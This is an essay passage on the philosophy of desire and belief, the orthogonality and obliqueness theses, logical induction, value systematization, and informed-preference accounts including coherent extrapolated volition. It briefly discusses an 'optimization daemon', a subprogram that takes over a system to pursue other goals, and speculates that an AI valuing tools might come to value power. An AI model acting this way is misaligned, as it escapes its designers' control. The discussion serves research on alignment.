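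Dropping Invariance creates a problem. Everything an agent learns ends up equally desirable once she has learned it, so by Lewis's equation she must be equally confident that it is good. If she learned that a friend had survived, she would have to be as confident that the survival was good as she would have been that the drowning was good, had she learned that the friend had drowned. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of "good" shift with the agent's expectations. Their account is consistent, but goodness then becomes a measure of how much better something is than the agent expected, which isn't what most anti-Humeans mean by it.

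Bradley and Stefánsson make the simpler objection that the equation measures how sure we are that something is good rather than how good it is. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard, and our credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be good. The equation then makes saving both only about 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann, when it seems about twice as desirable.

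In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces the credence that A is good with the expected goodness of the world if A is true:

V(A) = sum over all degrees *i* of (*i* × C(the world is good to degree *i* | A))

Suppose the world has a goodness of 0 if both friends drown, 1 if one survives and 2 if both do. If Bob has an even chance of surviving, whether or not Ann does, then "Ann survives" has a desirability of (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5, and "both survive" has a desirability of 2.

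Broome's equation is consistent with decision theory, and Humeans can accept it too. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny this. Decision theory doesn't settle which view is right. Williams notes that anti-Humeans may want more than the equation provides, because it links desires to judgements about whole worlds rather than to beliefs such as "it would be good to give this money to charity".

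So Lewis showed only that no fixed proposition "A is good" can have a credence that always equals the desirability of A, if the values of complete worlds stay fixed and the agent can learn propositions like the colleague's. He didn't show that beliefs can't motivate. Piller points out in *Doing What Is Best* that the argument would work equally well if "good" meant "best from my own point of view", and that no plausible theory of rationality denies that a reflective person wants to do what she thinks best. The argument also doesn't directly undermine Gregory's view, because he takes the strength of a desire to be the weight the person gives to the reason, not her confidence that the reason exists.

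### Preferences as predictions

Some neuroscientists treat wants as beliefs in a different way. According to predictive-processing theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. Karl Friston's theory of active inference explains movement in the second way. When a woman raises her arm, her brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives little weight to the sensations of an arm at rest, and her reflexes then move the arm until the prediction is true.

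The theory treats larger goals similarly. The agent assigns high prior probabilities to the observations it prefers. The philosopher Andy Clark has called this picture a "desert landscape" because it contains expectations but no goals or rewards as such.

Models of active inference commonly score a plan like this:

score = expected value of ln(preferred probability of what the agent observes) + expected information gain

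The walker with the umbrella shows how close this is to expected utility. Dividing her first set of utilities by 5 changes none of her choices and gives 2 for being dry with free hands, 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet. To turn these into probabilities, we raise the number *e* to the power of each utility and divide by the total. The results are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose she will see what the weather does either way, so both plans teach her the same amount. With a credence of 0.6 in rain, the rest of the score is:

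- Taking the umbrella: ln 0.245 = −1.41
- Leaving it at home: (0.6 × ln 0.090) + (0.4 × ln 0.665) = −1.61

She takes the umbrella because it scores 0.2 higher, the same margin as when we calculate expected utility from the same numbers (1 against 0.8). The information term does add something to expected utility, because it can lead an agent to seek knowledge that it will never use. Otherwise, the model just replaces each utility with the logarithm of a probability.

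The walker's preferred probabilities behave differently from her other credences. Her preferred probability of getting wet is 0.09, but she thinks the probability is 0.6 if she leaves the umbrella at home. The model needs both numbers to choose a plan. Getting wet every day for a month should change her forecast without making her prefer getting wet. Modellers therefore usually keep the preferred probabilities fixed while the agent learns about the world.

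The distinction between desire and belief is least clear in the case of the arm, where one prediction both represents the movement and causes it. But this prediction has to persist despite sensory evidence that the arm is still at rest, and Smith's test for a desire, as opposed to a belief, is that it persists despite contrary perception.

In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press argue that theories which explain everything by the mismatch between expectation and reality leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained. People often want things they don't expect. A patient may be almost certain that she will die within a year and still want very much to live. A theory that gives her only one expectation about her survival will misdescribe either what she believes or what she wants. To describe both, it has to give her a second expectation, and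 it then still separates belief from desire under different names.

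## The view that goals and knowledge develop together

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the obliqueness thesis in 2024 as an alternative to both strong orthogonality and Nick Land's view that all goals converge. Taylor holds that greater intelligence changes an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

Taylor calls a part of an agent "orthogonal" if it hardly depends on intelligence, and "diagonal" if it settles on one answer as intelligence grows. People who separate values from beliefs usually expect values to be orthogonal and beliefs to be diagonal, so two agents who kept learning would agree on more and more facts but still want different things. Taylor thinks real agents don't divide this way, because some parts of them change with thought but don't converge. For example, animals with very simple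 brains are rarely social, so they are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and an animal that can't do mathematics can't love a proof for its elegance.

These examples don't refute strong orthogonality, which already allows that some goals are harder to pursue than others. Taylor has a better argument, based on the length of the program needed to specify a mind. She takes strong orthogonality to imply that this length is roughly the sum of the lengths needed for the intelligence and the goal. But a goal that reuses concepts the mind already has needs less extra code. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits and each of two goals takes 1,000 bits on its own, but one goal adds only 100 bits because it reuses existing concepts. An agent with that goal takes 1,000,100 bits, while an agent with the other takes 1,001,000.

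The difference is less than 0.1 per cent, so a skilled designer could build either agent with about the same effort. But if the bits were chosen at random, each extra one would halve the odds of getting that agent, and 900 extra bits would make it 2^900 times less likely. Machine learning is also a search, though a far less blind one. So strong orthogonality could be nearly true of designed minds but badly wrong about minds found by a search.

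### Limited agents and consistent preferences

Taylor's main argument is that real agents have limited computing power and must take shortcuts, so their preferences tend to be inconsistent. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. If she has tea and will pay 10p for each swap to a drink she prefers, a trader can sell her cocoa, then coffee, then the tea she started with, and keep 30p. Decision theorists call this a "money pump". Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice and fix such problems, so their preferences will tend to be more consistent.

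The drinker can escape the cycle by giving up any one of her three preferences, and her favourite will then be tea, coffee or cocoa, depending on which she drops. Consistency requires her to drop at least one but doesn't determine which. This fits the obliqueness thesis well, but the example is a weaker objection to the idea that an agent could keep a goal that was consistent from the start. A simple machine that makes paperclips by crude rules has no cyclic preferences to fix, and greater intelligence could improve its methods without giving it a reason to want anything else.

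Researchers can use language models to test whether more capable agents are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models are more consistent, but Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model would rather see a sick friend partly recover than receive a pet parrot, it shouldn't choose the parrot over the friend's full recovery. The researchers used an AI model to write seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive, and kept the 100 sets that passed their checks. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, asking 20 times about each pair. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table gives the share of comparisons that three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed.

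| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, but all three did much better when they had time to reason. The test counts even one small dip as a failure, so the scores may exaggerate how inconsistent the models are. The results still only partly support Taylor, because longer reasoning seems to make preferences more consistent but larger model size doesn't reliably do so.

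Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report a result in *The Hot Mess of AI* that seems to conflict with this. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. They measured incoherence by how much of a model's error was random, like the error of a clock that is fast on some days and slow on others instead of always ten minutes fast. Both results could be right, because theirs concerns mistakes on tasks and that of Ajavi and colleagues concerns choices between outcomes. In that case, an agent could have more consistent preferences after more thought and still act on them more erratically.

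### Describing the same agent in two ways

Taylor also argues from the fact that different pairs of credences and utilities can predict the same choices. She constructs a second pair by doubling the weight an agent gives to some possibility, halving the agent's utilities wherever that possibility holds, and rescaling the credences to add up to 1.

For the woman with the umbrella and her first set of utilities (5, 0 and 10), doubling the weight on rain raises her credence in it from 0.6 to 0.75. Halving the utilities in rain makes carrying the umbrella worth 2.5 on a wet day, but it is still worth 5 on a dry one. The new expected utilities are:

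- Taking the umbrella: (0.75 × 2.5) + (0.25 × 5) = 3.125
- Leaving it at home: (0.75 × 0) + (0.25 × 10) = 2.5

These are the old scores of 5 and 4, each divided by 1.6, so she still takes the umbrella.

Taylor's new utility depends on the weather as well as the outcome, although Taylor writes it as a function of the outcome alone. The construction therefore works only if "carrying an umbrella in the rain" and "carrying an umbrella in the sun" count as different outcomes, or if the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. It is a special case of the rescaling that makes Mr Smith's bets hard to interpret.

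Taylor argues that intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so if we can redescribe beliefs as values, intelligence probably affects values too. The conclusion doesn't follow. A forecast that lowers the woman's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.4 under the old description lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.57 under the new one. Under both descriptions, she now leaves the umbrella at home, but her utilities haven't changed.

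Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, but she uses it well against Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips. The experiment replaces a strange desire with a strange belief, because most readers find it easier to imagine being paid for paperclips than loving them. As people became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens to trust and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip. Taylor suggests that if wanting paperclips is like having such beliefs, it should change too. A defender of orthogonality can answer that the example was meant to show only how well an agent could plan. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no belief about payment to revise.

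### A market in mathematical statements

Someone who is unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 doesn't need to observe anything. She needs to do more arithmetic. Standard probability theory has no room for this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of mathematics, so she would have to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, which Taylor co-wrote, describe how a reasoner could have sensible credences before it finds a proof. It runs a kind of stock market:

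1. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of the share is the reasoner's credence, so a price of 30 cents means a credence of 0.3.
2. A theorem-prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.
3. Every day, computer programs look at the past prices and place orders to buy and sell. The reasoner takes more programs into account as time goes on.
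4. The reasoner combines their orders and looks for prices at which the programs, taken together, would have almost nothing to gain by trading.

A reasoner counts as a "logical inductor" if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A program could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on every new share. Any program that spots a pattern can profit similarly until the prices reflect the pattern. For example, if nobody has a quick way to predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a credence of about 0.1 to a distant digit being 7, long before it can calculate that digit.

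Every price eventually settles, because if one kept swinging, a program could make endless profits by buying low and selling high. A statement's price ends up at 1 if it has a proof and at 0 if it has a disproof, but some statements have neither. For example, Euclid's first four postulates neither prove nor disprove his fifth, which concerns parallel lines, and there are consistent geometries with and without it. One reasoner's credence in such a statement could settle at 0.3 and another's at 0.7.

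Taylor slightly overstates the case in saying that these credences can end up at any probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they can't reach 0 or 1, and that in the limit they must fit the reasoner's credences in related statements. The reasoner's early beliefs don't have to be good. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only what happens in the long run.

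Taylor thinks values might develop in the same way. Suppose we gave the reasoner a new symbol for how good an outcome is. It might have no proof that a world with more art is better than one with more comfort, so its credence in that statement would be partly a free choice. But as it thought more, it would adjust that credence to fit its other judgements. Designers couldn't simply set these value-like credences aside at the start, because it is hard to know which statements will never have a proof. If the reasoner could begin with fixed probabilities and just condition on each new theorem, part of that starting point might serve as its values. MIRI researchers looked for a version of logical induction that works this way but didn't find one.

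This is the most original part of Taylor's case, but it relies on leaving the meaning of "good" open. If a designer defined an outcome's value as the number of paperclips in it, the reasoner would still revise its estimates of that number, but the number itself would be fixed, like a digit of π. The values would shift only where the definition had gaps, for instance over whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip. One critic of Taylor also pointed out that a goal that depends on a statement with no proof or disproof is itself hard to pursue, and strong orthogonality allows for that difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is too inefficient to use and doesn't make decisions. It shows how an agent's judgements could develop obliquely, but it isn't evidence that any real agent's goals do.

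Taylor also worries that a program searching through huge numbers of other programs might find one that acts as an agent, takes over the system and pursues different goals. AI researchers call such a program an "optimization daemon". For example, a trader in the market might manipulate prices to bring about something in the outside world. Taylor concludes that simple designs with separate parts for beliefs and values will tend to break down when they have enough computing power. But her examples are thought experiments about particular designs, and another critic was confident that engineers could build defences.

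### Reflection and simpler values

People who think hard about ethics often notice that two cases are more alike than they seemed, and change their values to match. Someone might believe that her survival depends on keeping the same atoms, then learn that physics gives no way to tell one carbon atom from another, and stop caring which atoms she has. Others accept every premise of a well-known argument for the "Repugnant Conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, and have to give up a premise if they reject the conclusion. Taylor finds it hard to see how such changes could just be new information applied to the same values.

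Some of these changes could be changes in belief alone. If the woman had always wanted to treat like cases alike, learning that two cases were alike would change her beliefs but not that wish. Taylor also notes that people who have thought most about these questions are more likely to accept the surprising answers, but people who like tidy theories may be more willing to think about such questions in the first place. The Repugnant Conclusion is a better example for Taylor because, as with the three drinks, reflection forces a change but doesn't determine which one.

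In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar process. He suggests that an agent can come to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. If she used to value honesty for its own sake, she may now value it only as a means and start lying whenever that is useful.

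Ngo thinks agents balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have, much as scientists balance simplicity against fitting the data. He calls keeping existing values "conservatism". The balance varies by subject. Many people look for general principles in ethics, but hardly anyone does so for their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. An AI that had learned to acquire resources might come to care only about money if its later training involved no other resource.

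Which values seem simple depends on the concepts an agent already has. As Ngo points out, it would be strange to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Two agents with the same values but different beliefs could therefore simplify those values differently. An AI that valued curiosity and access to tools might come to value power over the world, while one that valued human morality and cooperation might come to value benevolence in general. Ngo admits that this is very speculative.

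One critic asked why an agent that cared about three things would switch to caring about a simpler rule that generates them. The critic suggested that the agent could instead use the rule as a shortcut and check from time to time that it still served all three. Ngo answered that old values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, or even what counts as lying. An agent can keep them and put up with the gaps, or simplify them and accept that they will change.

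The critic's best counterexample was someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. Ngo's explanation is convincing for a value like honesty, but learning what the gear does in the larger machine gives this person no reason to want a different speed. Another reader compared moral judgement to chess, where experts add exceptions to their rules as they improve, so greater skill doesn't always make values simpler.

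### Design and competition

These arguments don't refute the weak orthogonality thesis. Taylor thinks something like a paperclip-maker seems possible, and an agent with a precise, consistent goal would find little to correct when it reflected on that goal. She disputes the strong form because she wants to predict which minds people are likely to create. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question* similarly proposes asking, for a specific goal, whether developers could realistically build a general intelligence that has it. If Taylor is right, the answer will depend on how well the goal fits with the rest of the mind.

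*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts Taylor's view but sides with Land on where competition leads. It argues that a paperclip-maker would have to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of its latest physics, and could lose to rivals that don't have to do this. It also argues that even an agent with no rivals left would have to keep thinking to stay in control. The essay lists findings that would count against its argument, such as capable models keeping their exact training goals through major changes in their concepts, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that seek intelligence.

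Critics replied that strong orthogonality concerns which agents a skilled designer could build, not which ones competition favours. Another objection was that thinking uses energy, so competition might favour agents only just intelligent enough to copy themselves and consume whatever they find. Ants, for example, do very well without much intelligence. Taylor answered that humans can do things ants can't, and that the winners of a conflict would probably combine several levels of intelligence. If so, competition might preserve a mixture of goals rather than produce a single one.

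### What would be left to choose

The AI safety writer Wei Dai objected that obliqueness makes little practical difference. Dai argued that if superintelligent machines could end up with different values, and we should want only some of those values, then influencing which ones they have is as important as ever. Taylor agrees that some room for influence remains, but thinks there is less than Dai does. She compares it to steering a boat in a current, where the pilot must allow for the current but can still choose between destinations.

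Taylor also doubts that present human values can be translated into the concepts of a much more intelligent mind, because the attempts so far seem unsatisfactory to her. Dai replied that this is very weak evidence that the problem can't be solved. He is right, because many hard problems had only unsatisfactory answers until someone solved them. Taylor then argued more convincingly that a rule for choosing the least distorted translation would itself express a preference. But that suggests there may be several acceptable translations, not that there are none.

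Taylor guesses that goals and intelligence are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal. A commenter guessed 60 degrees. Nobody has defined this angle, and Taylor admits she doesn't know exactly what question she is answering. A definition would need measures of intelligence and of the distance between goals, and a way to decide which agents to include. Her arguments don't support such a small angle, because the drinker could end up preferring any of the three drinks, and two logical inductors could disagree forever about Euclid's fifth postulate.

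## The view that true goals are what an agent would want if it knew more

Reflection can change what people want, and some of the changes look like corrections, so many philosophers have tried to distinguish what a person wants now from what the person really wants. The standard example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. A man would like a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him contains petrol, but he believes it is gin, so he wants to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams thinks it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to do this, although the man thinks he has one.

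If the man drank the petrol, we could explain this in the usual way, by citing a desire and a belief. The explanation would have the same form if the bottle had contained gin, so someone who only wanted to predict the man could ignore his mistake. Williams also cares about what the man could discover by thinking well. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he is wrong about what it is. His desire for gin doesn't depend on a mistake, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it. Williams therefore concludes that the man has no reason to drink.

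Good deliberation involves more than correcting mistakes. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining. Someone who favours a change may stop wanting it once she vividly imagines living with it. But Williams thinks deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could take him from his present motives to enlisting, then in Williams's view the family's claim is very probably false. On this view, two people who knew all the same facts could have reasons to do opposite things.

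### Accounts of informed preference

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines a person's informed preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi had earlier called these "true preferences". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and would choose medicine B because he thinks it is the best treatment. The best treatment is actually medicine A, so his informed preference is for A.

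Harsanyi's explanation of how we form preferences relies on the distinction between belief and desire. When we choose between two concerts, we make factual assumptions about how good the music will be and whether our friends will be there. How much we care about music and friends depends on our temperament and experience. Correct information is the same for everyone, so Harsanyi concludes that any differences between people's informed preferences must come from their attitudes.

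Harsanyi's view limits how far an observer can criticise someone's choices. For example, Peter could become either a mathematician or a historian, and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of finding a job. But if Peter doesn't want to choose a career by how valuable the subject is, Harsanyi thinks the observer can't call his choice wrong on the grounds that mathematics is more valuable.

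Besides correcting for missing information, Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands dozens of times a day, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. The hand-washer may know every relevant fact about germs and still feel the urge. To set it aside, we need a view about which of his wants are really his, as well as which of his beliefs are true.

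The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of whether a desire is rational in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, what would happen if she satisfied the desire and what would happen if she didn't. The desire is rational if it survives. Brandt allowed only facts and logic into the procedure, and ruled out praise, rewards and pressure from people with authority.

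Harsanyi objects that a drug addict's craving might survive Brandt's treatment and so count as rational, even if the addict had concluded after careful thought that he would be better off without it. Harsanyi would go by the addict's own considered judgement, especially if the addict had asked a doctor for help. Harsanyi's verdict is more believable, but he has to assume that we can recognise a well-considered judgement, whereas Brandt's test specifies exactly what must happen to a desire for it to count.

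Another problem is that a fully informed person might want things that would be useless to the person he was before. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton points out that someone who knew everything wouldn't want any more information, even if he had badly needed some before. So Railton asks what the fully informed self would want the actual self to want, if he were about to be in the actual self's position. Railton also assumes that the informed self has perfect imagination and makes no mistakes about how to reach his ends.

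Railton gives the example of Lonnie, who feels ill on a trip abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this and would want his actual self to want clear drinks, even though he would also know how unappealing his actual self would find them. Railton therefore says that clear drinks are good for Lonnie.

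Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances explain why clear drinks are good for him and why his informed self would recommend them. The recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him. Railton compares the informed self to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and has a credence of one fifth in a certain rate of decay. That credence depends on facts about the uranium and has no effect on how the uranium behaves. The facts about Lonnie can also shape his desires without anyone informing him of them. If he happens to buy a 7-Up when he is ill and feels better, and the same thing happens on later trips, he may come to want clear drinks when he is ill without ever learning why they help.

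Railton defends the idea that there is a definite answer to what someone with complete knowledge would want by arguing that beliefs and desires vary together. People with very different careers and ways of life usually have very different beliefs, and as people's beliefs become more alike, so do their desires. If full information fixes all of someone's beliefs, it may also fix most of their desires. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because instrumental goals change with beliefs. People who came to agree on the facts would want more of the same things even if their final goals did not depend on their beliefs.

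Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discuss a general form of these accounts, on which something is valuable if we would be disposed to favour it under suitable conditions. Smith hoped this would explain how a moral judgement can be a belief and still be reliably connected with motivation. If a woman believes that, under suitable conditions, she would want to visit her mother, but has no desire to, her belief conflicts with her desires. Smith thinks she is then irrational, perhaps because she is exhausted or depressed.

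In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith took the suitable conditions to be full rationality. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes making her desires fit together into a systematic whole. A person has reason to do what her fully rational self would advise. This resembles Railton's account, except that Smith expected all fully rational advisors to give the same advice about the same circumstances, whereas Railton sees no need to assume that everyone has the same basic interests. If Smith is right, some final goals are incompatible with full knowledge and perfect reasoning. That would be consistent with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because someone can be excellent at planning without being rational in Smith's sense.

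In his part of the symposium, Lewis defines a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who hates his craving wants the drug but doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible, so Lewis puts less weight on deliberation than Smith does. His definition leaves open who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, something counts as a value only if everyone would be disposed to value it, and there may be few such things.

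### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) turns a similar idea into a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should aim at. He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Someone who gave Fred box A would be doing what he asked without helping him.

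Fred's volition is harder to determine on questions he has never considered. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. He might also become someone his present self wouldn't recognise. But even now, when he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

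The proposal is that the AI should work out what humanity would want under four kinds of improvement:

- If we "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- If we "thought faster". Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one after another week of thought.
- If we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose that Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, then the plan isn't part of his volition.
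- If we "had grown up farther together". People change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI shouldn't predict what each person would come to want alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky says three things should make it more cautious. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when she would reject the banana if she got it and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

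Yudkowsky meant this to happen in stages. The programmers would write a first procedure for working out what people want, which he called the "initial dynamic". The AI would use it to work out what procedure humanity would prefer, and would then rewrite itself to follow that one. Humanity might prefer something quite different, or no such AI at all, in which case the machine would shut down. It should also stop safely if people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict. The programmers therefore wouldn't have to get everything right, but their first procedure would have to be good enough for the AI to identify a better one.

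He was never firmly attached to the details. Two days after writing the essay, he decided he had confused the starting procedure with a description of a pleasant future, and he added that he might abandon the whole idea in 2005. He didn't, and a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes a similar plan. The AI would consider the states of mind people might reach after bringing their principles and judgements into agreement, and replace its own code with whatever had the most consistent support among them.

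Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a simpler list of improvements: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. It also says that coherent extrapolated volition is far too complicated a goal for the first very powerful AI, which should carry out some limited task instead. The larger project could come later.

In a note he added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky was more doubtful. Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of combining people's wishes, in which everyone bargains and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. The random choice is then worth (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01 to everyone else, which is slightly worse than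 having no future. The 1 per cent could therefore demand control of everything in return for not creating their hell. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, shouldn't be trusted to build the system, and that building it probably wasn't a good project for humans at their present level of intelligence. The flaw concerns how to combine many people's wishes, so it isn't an objection to asking what one person would want if she knew more.

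Yudkowsky also uses the idea to explain what "right" means. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that someone who asks what is right is asking what she would want after this kind of improvement, and it names Harsanyi and Railton among the theory's closest predecessors. She means the improved wishes of her current mind, so taking a pill that made her want to murder children wouldn't make murder right. A paperclip-maker that learned everything would still make paperclips, and Yudkowsky doesn't think it would be making a mistake. He can consistently hold that knowledge corrects a person's goals and that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, because he doesn't think all minds would reach the same goals if they knew enough.

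### Replacing beliefs and simulating learning

"If she knew more" could refer to two procedures. *Substitution* keeps a person's utilities and replaces her credences with correct ones. *Simulation* works out what she would want after actually learning the facts. In the gin case, both procedures give the same answer, because the man prefers gin to petrol before and after he learns what is in the bottle.

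Harsanyi mainly has substitution in mind. He describes informed preferences as a person's own preferences "freed from the distorting effects" of factual errors. Since nobody has direct access to the truth, an observer has to rely on his own best information. When the future is uncertain, Harsanyi says the observer should use his own probabilities rather than the other person's. So two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Ron, judging by his own beliefs, will conclude that his informed preferences are the ones he already has.

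Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a simulation, since it asks what would happen to a desire if the person went through a certain experience. Railton also imagines someone whose mind contains all the information, and he admits that putting it there might disturb the wants we were trying to measure. (How far learning changes goals instead of revealing them is a separate question.)

Fred's choice between the boxes fits either reading, but the rest of Yudkowsky's proposal requires simulation, because growing up together isn't a change in anyone's credences. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that, as a description of how humans work, "we don't run on expected utility at all". If that is true, Fred may have no utilities for the AI to preserve while it corrects his credences.

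### When substitution gives opposite advice

Substitution has a problem even for someone who maximizes expected utility, because her choices may fit several pairs of credences and utilities. The wife of the paralysed man, for example, is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Her credence that he will stay paralysed is 10 per cent if a dollar matters equally to her either way, but about 18 per cent if it matters half as much when he is paralysed.

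Suppose that the correct probability is 15 per cent, and an adviser wants to tell her what she would choose if she knew this. In thousands of dollars, the policy gains her 90 if he stays paralysed and costs her 10 if he recovers. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, the cost counts as 20. The policy is then worth:

- If a dollar matters equally: (0.15 × 90) − (0.85 × 10) = 5
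- If a dollar matters half as much in paralysis: (0.15 × 90) − (0.85 × 20) = −3.5

So the adviser should tell her to buy the policy under the first description and decline it under the second, even though her past choices and the facts about her husband are the same in both cases.

This is because she is indifferent at her own credence, whatever that is, so the policy becomes worth buying only if the correct probability is higher. If the correct probability is 15 per cent, her husband is at greater risk than she thought if her credence was 10 per cent, but at less risk if it was 18 per cent. An adviser who doesn't know her credence therefore doesn't know whether he is raising or lowering it.

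The range of disagreement can be much wider. If a dollar were worth only a ninth as much to her when he is paralysed, her credence would be 50 per cent, and the advice would differ from the advice under the first description whenever the correct probability is between 10 and 50 per cent.

### When the description makes no difference

If the adviser gives her evidence instead of replacing her credence, the advice doesn't depend on the description, because the descriptions stay equivalent when she conditions on the evidence, as they did with the encouraging medical report. Suppose everyone agrees that a discouraging test result is 1.5 times as likely if her husband will stay paralysed as if he will recover. In the table, a dollar is worth 1 to her if he stays paralysed.

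| Worth of a dollar if he stays paralysed, relative to if he recovers | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1:9 | 1:6 | 14% | (1/7 × 90) − (6/7 × 10) = 4.3 |
| 1/2 | 2:9 | 1:3 | 25% | (1/4 × 90) − (3/4 × 20) = 7.5 |
| 1/9 | 1:1 | 3:2 | 60% | (3/5 × 90) − (2/5 × 90) = 18 |

She should now buy the policy under every description. The three values are on different scales, so only their signs matter. The most she should pay is also the same under each description, about $14,290.

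The descriptions differ only by a number in each state that multiplies her credence and divides her utilities. Conditioning leaves that number in both, so it still cancels. Substitution replaces her credence but keeps her utilities, so the number no longer cancels.

Treating "the probability is 15 per cent" as a piece of evidence doesn't solve the adviser's problem. If the woman trusts the doctor who tells her this, she will adopt the figure, and whether she then buys the policy will depend on how much money matters to her if she is paralysed and if she recovers. The likelihoods also differ between the two descriptions, because she would treat the doctor's remark as a sign of paralysis if she started at 10 per cent and as a sign of recovery if she started at 18 per cent. What she does after hearing it would be good evidence about which description is right.

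The problem also disappears if the adviser knows what will happen. If her husband will certainly stay paralysed, the policy gains her $90,000, and she should buy it as long as a dollar is worth anything to her. If he will certainly recover, she should save her $10,000. Changing the description multiplies all her utilities in a state by the same positive number, so it can't change which act is best in that state.

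The choice of description also matters little when the adviser is nearly certain. If the correct probability is 95 per cent, the adviser should recommend the policy even if a dollar is worth only 1/81 as much to her when paralysed, since her own credence would then be 90 per cent. The choice matters most when the adviser knows more than she does but is still unsure what will happen.

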